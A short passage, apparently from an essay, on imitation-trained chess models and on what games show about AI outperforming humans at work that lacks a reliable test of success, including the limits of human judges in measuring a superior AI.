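This method removes mistakes that players don't share. But a third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them, apparently because their games were less varied. The experiment gives no evidence that imitation alone could produce a lead over humans as large as AlphaZero's.

Games are therefore weak evidence that AI will soon far outperform people at work that has no easy and reliable test of success. They are better evidence of what testers would see if it did. The people judging the work would notice when AI caught up with them, but beyond that point their marks would become less and less useful for measuring how far ahead it was.
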